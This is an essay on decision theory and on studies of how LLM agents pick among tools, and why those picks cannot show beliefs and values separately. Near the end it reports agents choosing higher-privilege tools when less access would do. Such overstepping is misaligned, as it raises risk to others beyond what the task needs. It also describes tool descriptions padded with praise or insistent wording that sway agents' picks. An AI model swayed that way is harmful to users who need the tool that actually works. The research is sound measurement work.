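# Inferring what an agent values from its choice of tools when its beliefs about tool reliability are unknown

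## What does an agent's choice of tool reveal?

A large language model by itself only produces text. To look up a fact, run a program or send an email, it needs a tool, which is anything outside the model that it can call to get a result, such as a search engine, a code executor, a database or even another model. A model that acts through tools is called an agent, and developers often let an agent choose among several tools. Researchers can try to infer what a model values from those choices, as economists infer preferences from purchases. But an agent may pick one tool over another because it values what that tool delivers, or only because it expects the tool to work.

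### How a model calls a tool

Along with the user's request, the developer sends the model a list of available tools. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, each entry has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a specification of the inputs it takes. If the list includes a weather tool and the user asks about Paris, the model can reply with a structured request that names the tool and gives Paris as the location. The developer's program then runs the tool and sends the output back, and the model uses it to write its answer. Unless the developer restricts it, the model chooses whether to call a tool, which one to call, and how often.

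According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself and sees only a tool's specification and the results that come back, not the code behind a developer's tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says the model decides whether to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. The model therefore can't check beforehand whether a tool works. Its expectation has to come from the wording of the entry, earlier results in the same conversation, or training, which can give it much more experience with some tools than with others. Anthropic publishes specifications for a handful of common jobs, such as editing files and running shell commands, and it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with exactly those specifications. Anthropic says that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Someone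 comparing two entries in a list couldn't tell that the model had this history with one of them.

Rival tools for the same request are common because agents often find their tools in registries, which are public directories where each provider names and describes its own product. When several listings fit a request, the agent reads them and calls one (Wang, 2026, *Advertising to Agents*).

### Why read values from the choice?

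In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster argue that nobody who delegates an allocation of money can state in advance how to settle every trade-off, so the remaining ones depend on the model's default attitude to risk. They estimated that attitude from choices between assets and found all twelve of their models risk-averse, to differing degrees. In a broader study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made 23 models choose between pairs of possible states of the world and fitted a scale of values to each model's choices. They reported that such a scale accounted for the choices better in larger models.

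The options in that experiment were the outcomes themselves. A tool offers only a chance of an outcome, so a tool call may reflect the model's expectation of success as much as its values. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a model that calls a web search or a calculator expects the tool to help. This is reasonable for tasks where the only goal is a better answer, but it takes the model's goal as given, which is what someone studying values is trying to find out.

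Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that measuring how useful tools are does not show how useful the model believes them to be. When GPT-5.5 had to describe entities from real chat logs, it chose to search the web in 32% of cases and scored 0.85, the same as with no search at all. With the best choice of searches in hindsight, it would have searched only slightly more often, in 39% of cases, and scored 0.94. Some of that gap is luck that no model could foresee, because the hindsight figure depends on knowing how each case turned out both with and without the search. But they also report mismatches between expected and actual usefulness across their models and tasks.

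The two explanations also call for different remedies. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests two kinds of prompt on models that make medical diagnoses. One supplies a probability to shift what the model believes, and the other specifies how bad each kind of error is to shift what it prefers. Telling a model a tool's real success rate should change its choices if it avoids the tool out of distrust, but should have very little effect if it has no use for what the tool delivers.

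### Expected utility

Expected utility theory represents each of the two reasons with a separate number. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, and its utility measures how much the agent's choices favour it. Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now typically use it to mean only a measure of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and this measure implies nothing about feelings.

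The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth 5 in any weather, while going without is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. At a 60% chance of rain, going without has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. At a 40% chance, going without has an expected utility of 6, so a walker with the same tastes should leave the umbrella at home. An onlooker who saw only a walker without an umbrella could not tell whether the walker thought rain was unlikely or disliked umbrellas.

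For a tool, the probability that matters is the chance of success on which the agent acts. This is the believed reliability, p, and it need not match the tool's true success rate or any rate that an experimenter states. If tool k delivers an outcome with utility u_k when it works, the value of calling it is

V_k = p_k · u_k + (1 − p_k) · u_fail − c_k

Here u_fail is the utility of what the agent gets if the tool does not work, and c_k measures the money, delay or effort the call involves, on the same scale. The agent incurs c_k whether or not the tool works, so it is not multiplied by a probability.

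In the simplest case, a failed call returns nothing and leaves the agent where it was. But a call can also leave the agent worse off. Wu and colleagues found that, among 150 web-search tasks on which GPT-OSS-120B already did well unaided, forcing it to search lowered the factual quality of 48 answers. The zero of the utility scale is a convention, so an analyst can add the same amount to the utility of every outcome without changing the ranking of the tools. Multiplying all utilities and costs by the same positive number also preserves the ranking.

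Here, an agent's "belief" about a tool's reliability is whatever number, in this formula, predicts its picks, and it "prefers" one outcome to another if the formula predicts its picks by giving the first a higher utility. Whether language models have beliefs and desires in some fuller sense is disputed. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, little more is required, since a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers this position in connection with language agents. Others doubt that models are coherent enough to qualify. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which tests how well one inferred number predicts a model's responses, cites findings that models make contradictory choices under different framings and act against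 their stated beliefs. On either view, the formula can be useful if it predicts what the agent does.

### From values to choice probabilities

Agents do not pick the better option every time. A model that gets the same request twice may call a different tool the second time. The logit choice model allows for this by making the probability of an option rise smoothly with its advantage in expected utility. For two tools the formula is

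P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V_A − V_B)))

or, in an equivalent form, the natural logarithm of the odds of A against B equals β · (V_A − V_B). The precision parameter β sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes close to taking the better tool every time.

Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the utilities, because only the product of the two enters the formula, as Bierlaire notes in *Note on the scale parameter*. Double every utility and cost, halve β, and the predicted picks are the same. Analysts therefore fix one of them by convention. Yamin and colleagues set their β to 1 and report only ratios, such as the cost of a missed diagnosis relative to that of a false alarm. (Their β measures noise, so it divides the values instead of multiplying them.)

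The economist Daniel McFadden developed the model for travel choices and described its first big test in Access Magazine. Before BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, began to run, his team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden writes that his team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would use the bus once BART was there. Presumably the errors offset each other. A choice model can therefore predict totals almost exactly even if its account of why people choose as they do is faulty.

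The formula applies more literally to language models than to commuters. A model gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature (τ) controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster show that if the model must answer with a single token, say "A" or "B", this rule is exactly a logit choice model in which the scores serve as utilities and the temperature sets the size of the noise. If each score equals the option's value times a constant κ, plus a term common to all options, then β is κ/τ.

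That equivalence covers only the last step, from scores to picks. It does not establish that the scores follow expected utility, and Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Their result also covers only a single token, whereas a tool call runs to many tokens and may follow a stretch of reasoning. So for tool choice the logit model is an assumption, justified only if it fits the data. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) fits it to models' picks among tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, and *PriceBench* (2026) fits it to booking agents' picks. Both include a term for the option's place in the list.

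### Tool A and tool B

Suppose that an agent has two tools. Tool A delivers outcome X and tool B delivers outcome Y; X might be the abstract of a scientific paper and Y the full text. The agent prefers Y, with a utility of 1.2 against 1 for X. Failure is worth 0 with either tool, and the calls cost the same, so the costs cancel. But the agent trusts A more. Its believed reliabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, which gives, leaving out the common cost,

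V_A = 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

V_B = 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72

With β = 10, the advantage of 0.18 gives log odds of 1.8, so the agent picks A with probability P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86, even though it prefers Y.

Suppose an analyst sees the picks and assumes that both tools always work. The analyst would then attribute the lean towards A to a preference for X, when the agent actually prefers Y. If the analyst also knows that β is 10 and sets the utility of X at 1, they would estimate the utility of Y at 0.82, when the true figure is 1.2. More picks would not correct this error, only narrow the estimate around 0.82. If the agent had trusted both tools completely, it would have picked A about 12% of the time.

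An analyst who assumed that the agent trusted both tools at 0.8, or at 0.3, would make the same mistake as one who assumed perfect reliability, because the tool with the higher utility comes out ahead at any shared reliability above zero. In the example, the difference in trust drives the agent's picks. The tools tie when the agent believes B's reliability is 0.75, since B's expected value is then 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.90, the same as A's. If it believes both tools are 0.9 reliable, B's expected value is 1.08 and A's share of the picks falls to 14%, even though the agent's preferences have not changed.

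McFadden describes a human parallel, a map with an optical illusion that makes Bordeaux look closer to St. Emilion than to Margaux, though the distances are equal. Visitors who prefer the wines of Margaux might then go to St. Emilion instead, and an analyst who counted visitors would misjudge their taste. He doubts that this happens often, because people learn to distrust their eyes and add up the distances on the map. With a language model, the analyst usually cannot assume such a correction or tell from the picks whether one has occurred, because an agent that trusted both tools at 0.9 and valued Y at only 0.8 would also pick A 86% of the time.

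## Why can tool choices alone not show what an agent values?

If a failed call is worth 0 and both calls cost the same, the expected value of calling tool k is p_k · u_k minus that cost, where p_k is the tool's reliability as the agent believes it to be and u_k is the utility of a successful call. The cost cancels when the tools are compared, so the agent's choices depend on p_k and u_k only through their product. If one rises and the other falls by the same factor, the agent chooses exactly as before.

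### Agents that pick alike

The first agent in the table is the one from the example of tools A and B. The other two have different beliefs and different preferences.

| | p_A | p_B | u_X | u_Y | p_A · u_X | p_B · u_Y | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Y |
| Second agent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 | X |
| Third agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 0.72 | X |

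With β = 10, all three agents pick A about 86% of the time, so their choices don't distinguish the agent that prefers Y from the two that prefer X.

An analyst can construct more such agents by choosing any two reliabilities q_A and q_B that are above 0 and no greater than 1, then giving X the utility p_A · u_X / q_A and Y the utility p_B · u_Y / q_B. The products of reliability and utility are then the same as before, so whatever the analyst assumes about the agent's beliefs, some preferences will fit the picks perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the data, given the assumptions, fix it to one value. Here the picks don't identify the reliabilities, the utilities, or even which outcome the agent prefers.

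Watching the agent choose between A and B another thousand times would not help, because it would only give a better estimate of how often the agent picks A, and all three agents pick A equally often. Adding tools doesn't help either if each new tool has its own outcome. Each one adds two unknowns, its reliability and its utility, but the agent's choices depend only on the product of the two. Even recovering these products requires an option of known value, such as making no call, because a choice between A and B depends only on the difference between their products.

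A tool that can deliver more than one outcome tells us more about what the agent values. Suppose tool B can fetch either the abstract or the full text, and the agent thinks each request has a 0.6 chance of success. The agent then compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.6 × 1.2, and it would make the same choice at any shared reliability above zero. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* applies a related idea to people. By comparing bets with different prizes on the same event, an analyst can measure a client's utilities without knowing the client's beliefs. With tools, the assumption of equal reliability can fail, because full texts are often harder to get than abstracts. An agent that knew this might ask for the abstract even though it wanted the full text.

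### The result in decision theory

Economists and philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. In the standard theory, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent chooses among acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and a state is one way the facts the agent is unsure about might turn out. With two tools, A and B, one state might be that A works and B doesn't. Calling A is an act that gives outcome X in the states where A works and failure in the others.

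Let p(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and let u(s, x) be the utility of outcome x in that state. Utility may depend on the state as well as on the outcome. A local archive's copy of a web page, for example, may be worth more during a network outage, when no other copy is available. The expected utility of an act f, which gives the outcome f(s) in state s, is

EU(f) = Σ_s p(s) · u(s, f(s))

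Now choose any positive number a(s) for each state, multiply the probability of the state by it and divide the utilities in that state by it:

q(s) = p(s) · a(s) / K

w(s, x) = u(s, x) / a(s)

Here K is the sum of p(s) · a(s) over all states, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. a(s) cancels in each term of the new sum, so every act's expected utility is its old value divided by K. K is positive and the same for every act, so the ranking does not change. In a logit model, multiplying β by K restores the choice probabilities too. Baccelli (2017) describes this recipe in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* as an observation the economist Edi Karni has often made.

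The distortion can be large. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If she values money equally whether or not he recovers, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may instead think his chance is only 10% and value each dollar 81 times as much if he recovers. Multiplying the 10% chance of recovery by 81, then dividing both the result and the 90% chance of no recovery by K, which is 9, gives the first description's probabilities of 90% and 10%. Dividing the value of money after a recovery by 81 makes it equal in the two states.

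Every choice she could make between acts of this kind would fit both descriptions. As Tsakas points out, even an analyst who knew her preference between every pair of acts could not tell which belief was hers. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that one could describe all agents who satisfy Savage's conditions as having the same beliefs, for instance that every state is equally likely, and attribute every difference in their behaviour to their utilities. The third agent in the table is constructed in a similar way, with the trust in each tool set at 0.5.

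Because the rescaling divides all utilities within a state by the same number, it preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Baccelli concludes that choices among a rich enough set of acts essentially identify what an agent desires, at least in the states that affect its choices, even though they leave its beliefs open. This result helps little with tool choice if each tool delivers only one outcome. Each tool then has only one gap, between its outcome and a failure, and the agent's choices do not show how that gap compares with another tool's.

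Tool choice can also involve a second kind of rescaling. If the states are "the call succeeds" and "the call fails", their probabilities depend on which tool the agent calls. Baccelli calls this act-dependence. The usual example is a manager whose effort makes high profits more likely but is unpleasant for her, so both the probabilities and the utilities depend on what she does. The two effects can cancel, and her choices then look like those of someone for whom neither depends on the act. An agent that is more skilled with one tool and finds it less effort to use could be in a similar position.

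### Savage's assumption

Savage obtained unique beliefs by using state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Two of his postulates are meant to ensure this. Roughly, the third requires that an agent that prefers one outcome to another still prefers it when the choice affects what the agent gets in only one particular state. The fourth requires that which event an agent would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. If an agent satisfies these and Savage's other postulates, its choices can be described with a state-independent utility, and only one set of probabilities fits that description.

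Baccelli argues that neither postulate is a plausible demand of rationality. In one example, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. He gives each result a 50% chance, but he would become more cautious about money if she died. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance that can occur only if she lives than on her death. For a prize of 9, his preference reverses. This breaks the fourth postulate, but becoming more cautious after losing one's wife is not irrational.

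An agent can also satisfy all the postulates and still mislead the analyst. In another version of the story, Mr Smith would enjoy money half as much if his wife died. He still gives each outcome a 50% chance, but he bets as if her survival were twice as likely as her death, so Savage's method would put his belief in her survival at two thirds. Baccelli concludes that the postulates make it possible to describe an agent's utilities as state-independent but do not justify doing so. More bets could not reveal the error, because every bet fits both Mr Smith's actual beliefs and utilities and those that Savage's method assigns him.

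In a third version, nothing would matter to Mr Smith if his wife died, so he would put no value on a bet that paid out only if she did. Savage's method would therefore give her death a probability of zero. Similarly, if an agent never calls a translation tool, we can't tell from that alone whether it thinks the tool is broken or has no use for a translation.

Robert Aumann raised the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, published in 1987. Savage admitted that it was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have since denied that it matters. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports their argument that state-independence is a convenient convention and that every equivalent description predicts the same choices among acts. He replies that people often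 want to know an agent's beliefs for reasons other than predicting its choices. For example, an investor may want to know what a property expert expects house prices to do without caring whether the expert will buy a house.

The convention is harmless for forecasting choices from an unchanged list of tools, but it can fail once the agent learns something. If the first two agents in the table came to believe B works 90% of the time, the first would now prefer B, while the second would still lean towards A. Predicting whether better information would change an agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing which kind of agent it is.

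The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offers a different defence. Savage's theorem leaves room for other formulas that match an agent's psychology better, but the encyclopedia suggests that the best explanation of the agent's preferences is that expected utility captures its actual beliefs and desires. This may be a good reason to prefer expected utility to rival theories, but it doesn't help much here because the rescaled descriptions also use expected utility. Choosing among them would take a separate argument that utilities stay the same across states.

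Even that argument would not help an analyst who has only seen A deliver X and B deliver Y. The three agents in the table make the same choices even though none has utilities that vary with the state. Savage could separate beliefs from utilities because his acts attach any outcome to any state, including X to the states in which B works. If both tools delivered X, a preference for A would suggest that the agent trusts A more, provided that it values X equally from either tool. For tools, this condition plays the same role as Savage's assumption.

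Some decision theorists address this problem by letting the agent influence which state occurs. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that it can be solved even when the agent has no such influence. Tsakas adds bets on a related event in which the agent has no separate stake. These solutions all need more than a record of the agent's choices from a fixed list.

### What a pick still reveals

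Picks do limit what the agent can value, provided that the analyst knows something about its beliefs. Suppose again that the calls cost the same and that a failure is worth 0 with either tool. Suppose also that the agent would rather have X or Y than a failure, so that both utilities are positive. Leaving noise aside for the moment, an agent that picks A must satisfy

p_A · u_X ≥ p_B · u_Y

and dividing both sides by p_A · u_Y gives

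u_X / u_Y ≥ p_B / p_A

In the example, p_B / p_A is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so picking A shows that the agent values X at least two thirds as much as Y. It doesn't show which one the agent prefers, because the agent could value Y up to 1.5 times as much as X and still pick A.

Picking B would have been far more informative. By the same reasoning, Y would have to be worth at least 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as much as X. An agent that picks the tool it trusts less gives up some chance of success, and under these assumptions only a better outcome can make up for that. If it picks the tool it trusts more, the difference in trust may be the whole explanation. If it trusts both tools equally, both bounds equal 1, and its pick shows which outcome it values at least as much as the other.

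An analyst will rarely know exactly how reliable the agent believes each tool to be. Suppose the analyst knows only that p_A is between 0.8 and 0.95 and p_B is between 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent picks A, the analyst can conclude only that X is worth at least 0.5 / 0.95, or 0.53, times as much as Y, which leaves open which one the agent prefers. If it picks B, Y is worth at least 0.8 / 0.7, or 1.14, times as much as X, so the agent prefers Y. If p_B could be as high as 0.85, that bound would fall to 0.94, and picking B would no longer establish a preference for Y.

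The analyst can do better if β is known and the agent may also decline to call a tool, since the frequencies of its picks then reveal the two products. In the example these are 0.90 and 0.72, and their ratio is 1.25. The ratio of utilities is therefore exactly

u_X / u_Y = 1.25 · p_B / p_A

With the ranges above, the ratio lies between 0.66 and 1.09. This interval contains the true value, 1 / 1.2 or 0.83, but it also contains 1, so the analyst still can't tell which outcome the agent prefers. If the analyst could establish that the agent's belief p_B is below 0.64, the whole interval would fall below 1, which would show that the agent prefers Y.

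These bounds are reliable only if their assumptions hold. Suppose an agent values success with either tool at 1 and believes that A works with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. If calling A reduces its utility by 0.4 and calling B reduces it by 0.05, the agent expects 0.50 from A and 0.55 from B, so it picks the tool it trusts less. The same can happen when both calls reduce utility equally but one tool's failures are worse. If a failed call to A corrupts a file, at a utility of −5, while a failed call to B returns nothing, then before subtracting the equal reduction, A is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and B is worth 0.6.

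Forced choices can also mislead an analyst. Suppose a developer requires the agent to call one of two tools and the agent wants neither outcome, so both utilities are negative. If each outcome has a utility of −1, A is worth −0.9 and B is worth −0.6. The agent picks B because B is more likely to fail. An analyst who assumed positive utilities would conclude that the agent strongly prefers Y, when it dislikes X and Y equally. If the agent were allowed to call neither tool, it would usually do so, which would reveal the mistake.

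### Noise is a separate problem

The bounds treat each pick as proof that the agent values the chosen call at least as much as the other. But the agent in the example picks B about 14% of the time even though calling A has the higher expected utility, so a single pick of B could mislead an analyst. Repeated picks quickly reduce this risk, since the agent would pick B in most of five independent choices only about 2% of the time. In the long run, it picks the tool with the higher expected utility more often. For noisy agents, the bounds should therefore be based on the tool the agent picks more often.

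Larger samples also make the estimates more precise. After 100 picks, an analyst who knew β could typically estimate the difference between the two expected utilities, which is 0.18, to within about 0.06. After 10,000 picks, the margin would be about 0.006. But the difference is 0.18 for all three agents in the table, so estimating it more precisely doesn't help distinguish them. In the case with known ranges, more picks would bring the estimated interval for u_X / u_Y closer to 0.66–1.09 but could never make it narrower than that.

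## What do models choose when the tools do the same job?

Suppose that tools A and B both deliver outcome X. The agent then has no reason to pick A for what it delivers, so any lean towards A must have another source. One possibility is a tool-specific term, t_k, which is a pull towards a tool that comes neither from its outcome nor from its believed reliability. A familiar name or a place at the top of the list might have this effect. With that term added, the difference in value between the two tools is

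V_A − V_B = (p_A − p_B) · (u_X − u_fail) − (c_A − c_B) + (t_A − t_B)

The utility of X now affects the choice only by scaling the difference in believed reliability. If p, c and t are the same for both tools, the agent should pick each one half the time, however much it values X. So if the agent consistently prefers one of two equivalent tools, it may expect that tool to work more often or cost less, or it may be attracted to something that has no bearing on the result.

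Raising the stakes should help to distinguish trust in a tool's reliability from a tool-specific pull or a lower cost. Take β = 10, with X worth 1 and failure worth 0. If the agent believes that A is 10 percentage points more reliable than B, the log odds are 1 and it picks A 73% of the time. An agent that thinks the tools equally reliable but has a pull of 0.1 towards A also picks it 73% of the time. If success becomes worth three times as much, the agent that trusts A more should pick it 95% of the time, while agents that feel the pull or find A cheaper should stay at 73%. This assumes that β, the costs and the pull do not change with the stakes, and that the experimenter knows how to make success worth more to the agent.

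The tools also have to look equivalent to the agent. If only one of two weather services mentions hourly forecasts in its listing, the model may expect different outcomes from them. The cleanest design is to offer two copies of the same tool that differ in one thing.

### Editing one description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, offered models a tool alongside a copy with an edited description. They ran each pair in both orders so that position in the list favored neither version. The edits included assertive wording that pressed the model to call the tool, a claim that the tool was actively maintained, brand names and numerical claims. Some edits led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often as the original. The researchers also tested the edits against one another and compared their effects across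 17 models.

A ratio of ten to one, or log odds of 2.3, can reflect a weak preference if β is high. At β = 10 and with an outcome worth 1, the edit would have to raise believed reliability by 23 percentage points to produce that ratio, say from 0.70 to 0.93. At β = 100, a rise of about two points would be enough.

The claim of active maintenance may be good evidence of reliability, since neglected tools tend to break when the services behind them change. If reliable tools carry the claim twice as often as unreliable ones, an agent that started at even odds should think the tool is 67% likely to be reliable, but it should ignore the claim if unreliable tools carry it just as often. To test whether the agent prefers the tool with the claim because it believes that tool is more reliable, one could show it that both tools had succeeded on their last hundred calls. The claim would then add very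 little information, so a preference based on that belief should mostly disappear, provided that the agent takes the record into account.

Assertive wording is harder to defend as evidence of reliability, because a provider's insistence that a model should call its tool hardly shows that the tool works. The model may be following the wording as an instruction, which would make the effect specific to that tool. A brand name may be evidence of reliability if large companies run more dependable services, or it may only be familiar from training. One could test this by putting a famous car maker's name on a translation tool. If models then chose the tool as often as they did when it carried a famous software company's name, familiarity would be the better explanation.

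In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang tried to separate the effect of empty praise from that of information. Wang built the tool descriptions from blocks, so that adding praise changed neither the functional text nor the length. Wang used four kinds of praise: superlatives such as "world-class", popularity with developers, endorsement by experts, and promises of delighted users. Together, they raised a tool's share of the picks by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. For nano, a single superlative raised the share by 31 points, and a checkable specification, such as a 9 km forecast grid, raised it by 28.

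An agent that treated descriptions only as evidence should presumably have given more weight to the checkable claim. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a finer grid implies a better forecast, which changes the outcome and not just the chance of getting it.

Trials in which the praised tool couldn't do the job are more informative. When the tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise, so any effect the praise had was too weak to outweigh a failure the models could predict. But when the tool fell short on a numerical limit, praise raised the rate at which nano picked it from 16% to 51%. The worst case was a 300 MB file, with one tool limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

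Praise also reduced correct picks less when the listing gave the limits in separate fields. When the limits were in ordinary prose, praise cut nano's correct picks on numeric limits from 84% to 49%, dividing the odds of a correct pick by about 5.5. When they were in fields, it cut correct picks from 88% to 75%, dividing the odds by about 2.4. A tool-specific term of constant size would have divided the odds by roughly the same factor both times. The results fit better with an agent that relies on praise when it struggles to judge whether the tool can do the job, though the fields may also have drawn attention away from the sales text. Wang made these comparisons after seeing the data, and they cover few applications. In an earlier exploratory experiment, no single kind of praise had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

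### Clusters of real tools

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted 50 real listings from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services, into ten clusters, each with five tools that did the same job, such as weather forecasting or language identification. For each cluster, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could handle. They gave every request to each of seven models five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

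They measured imbalance by the total variation distance between a model's picks and an even split. If tool i gets a share P_i of the picks and there are K tools, the distance is

δ = ½ · Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|

δ is the fraction of picks that would have to move to other tools to make all the shares equal. With five tools, an agent that gives 60% of its picks to one tool and 10% to each of the others has δ = 0.4. The maximum is 0.8, for an agent that always picks the same tool. They also calculated δ for places in the list, and the table gives both averages.

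| Model | Imbalance between tools | Imbalance between places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A strong preference for one tool limits how much an agent can favour one place in the list, and vice versa. Because the list rotates, an agent that always picks the same tool picks each place equally often, and an agent that always picks the first place picks each tool equally often. In most clusters, the models leaned heavily towards one tool or towards early places, and only a few showed a lot of both.

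Five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. They may have picked up on the same real differences between tools in the listings, or their training data may have given them similar habits. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the requests. This fits the reliability reading, since a matching description is some evidence that the tool can handle the request. But the evidence is weak, because across the 50 tools, the correlation between a model's picks and how closely the specific service's description resembled the requests was 0.41 for Qwen3, 0.33 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. Linear models using all seven measured features, including length, age and promotional wording, explained less than 40% of the variation in each model's picks.

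Blankenstein and colleagues then replaced text in the listings with random characters. The picks became more uneven, though they should have evened out if the preferences came only from what the descriptions said. Gemini's imbalance between tools rose to about 0.42 or 0.43 when they scrambled the descriptions and parameter explanations. It stayed about that high when they also scrambled the names, which left little intact except parts of the parameter lists. A preference that remains under these conditions is hard to explain as a judgment about which service works best, although the model could still have judged which call would be easiest to get right.

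They also trained the small model Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-identification service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8% of choices, still below the 20% that an even split would give. Most of the increase came in the first third of the training. Exposure alone can shift tool choice, but the experiment doesn't show how. The documents repeated the tool's description and often its parameters, so the model may have become more familiar with the name, more confident that the tool works, or better at calling it. Comparing the model's success rate with the tool before and after the training would show whether it got better at calling it.

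To reduce the imbalance, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the tools that could handle a request, then drew one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. For GPT-4.1 mini, imbalance between tools fell from 0.34 to 0.11 and imbalance between positions from 0.42 to 0.08. This makes the market fairer but doesn't explain the preference, because the agent no longer makes the final choice. It is also the right remedy only if the tools are equally good. One weather service remained underused after the change, and the researchers suggest that the model may struggle to call it correctly even when it is the only one available, in which case avoiding it would have been sensible.

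### What the call requires

A tool's parameters, the inputs that the model has to fill in, can affect both how much effort a call takes and how likely it is to succeed. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* tested five models from 2026 by changing one part of a tool's listing at a time, and changes to the parameters had the largest and most consistent effects. In most cases the models chose tools with separate fields over tools that bundled several inputs into a single object.

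One of its comparisons comes close to a proper test of whether beliefs about reliability explain the choices. Renaming an email tool's recipient field from "to" to "recipient_id" cut that tool's share of picks to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model, while renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. The requests contained an email address and no identifier, so a model that took the field to require an identifier would have expected the call to fail. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description of the field. If the word "recipient_id" itself had put the models off, the drop would presumably have persisted, since the word was still there.

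The preference for separate fields also depended on the request. For a tool that needs the owner and name of a code repository, all five models preferred two fields when the request gave the two items separately. When the request gave them as one path, the preference weakened in four models, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with a single field. This fits an agent that avoids rearranging its inputs, either to save effort or because it might make a mistake. A converter that never makes errors but still takes an extra step could help separate these explanations. If the preference remained, effort would be the more likely one.

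Risks to other people can matter too. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports that agents often choose tools with more access, or switch to them after a temporary failure, even when a tool with less access would do. An agent might do this because it expects the more powerful tool to run into fewer obstacles, or because it gives no weight to the added risk. The study does not establish why. If agents still chose the extra access after both tools had proved equally dependable, expected obstacles could not explain the choice.

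### Place in the list

If the experimenter rotates the tools, their order doesn't indicate which one works. Yet when Wang offered two identical listings, both nano and mini picked the first about 86% of the time. With two tools that differed only in a name, the five models in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* picked the first in 92% to 100% of trials on one task.

A model doesn't know that the order is random, and many search systems do put the best match first, so it may have learned to treat the order as a ranking. The order effect would then reflect a mistaken belief about the tools rather than a tool-specific pull. A simple test would be to tell the model that the list is in random order. The ranking explanation doesn't easily explain the behavior of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time in Wang's exploratory trials.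 On the task just mentioned, the same model always picked the first tool in three of the four comparisons, so even the direction of the effect can change within one model.

Order matters much less once something relevant distinguishes the tools. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second. In Wang's trials, nano's preference for a position disappeared whenever the tools differed in the region or language they covered. So the near-perfect preference for the first of two equivalent tools may often be only a tie-breaker. To measure how strong that preference is, an experimenter has to make the first tool worse and find how much worse it must be before the model switches.

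Listing each tool first equally often keeps position from favouring either one, but it can hide a real preference. Qwen3.7-Plus picked the first tool in every trial on that one task, whichever part of the listing varied. Each version therefore got exactly half the picks, as it would if the model were indifferent, but the model may have had a preference too weak to outweigh its tendency to pick the first tool.

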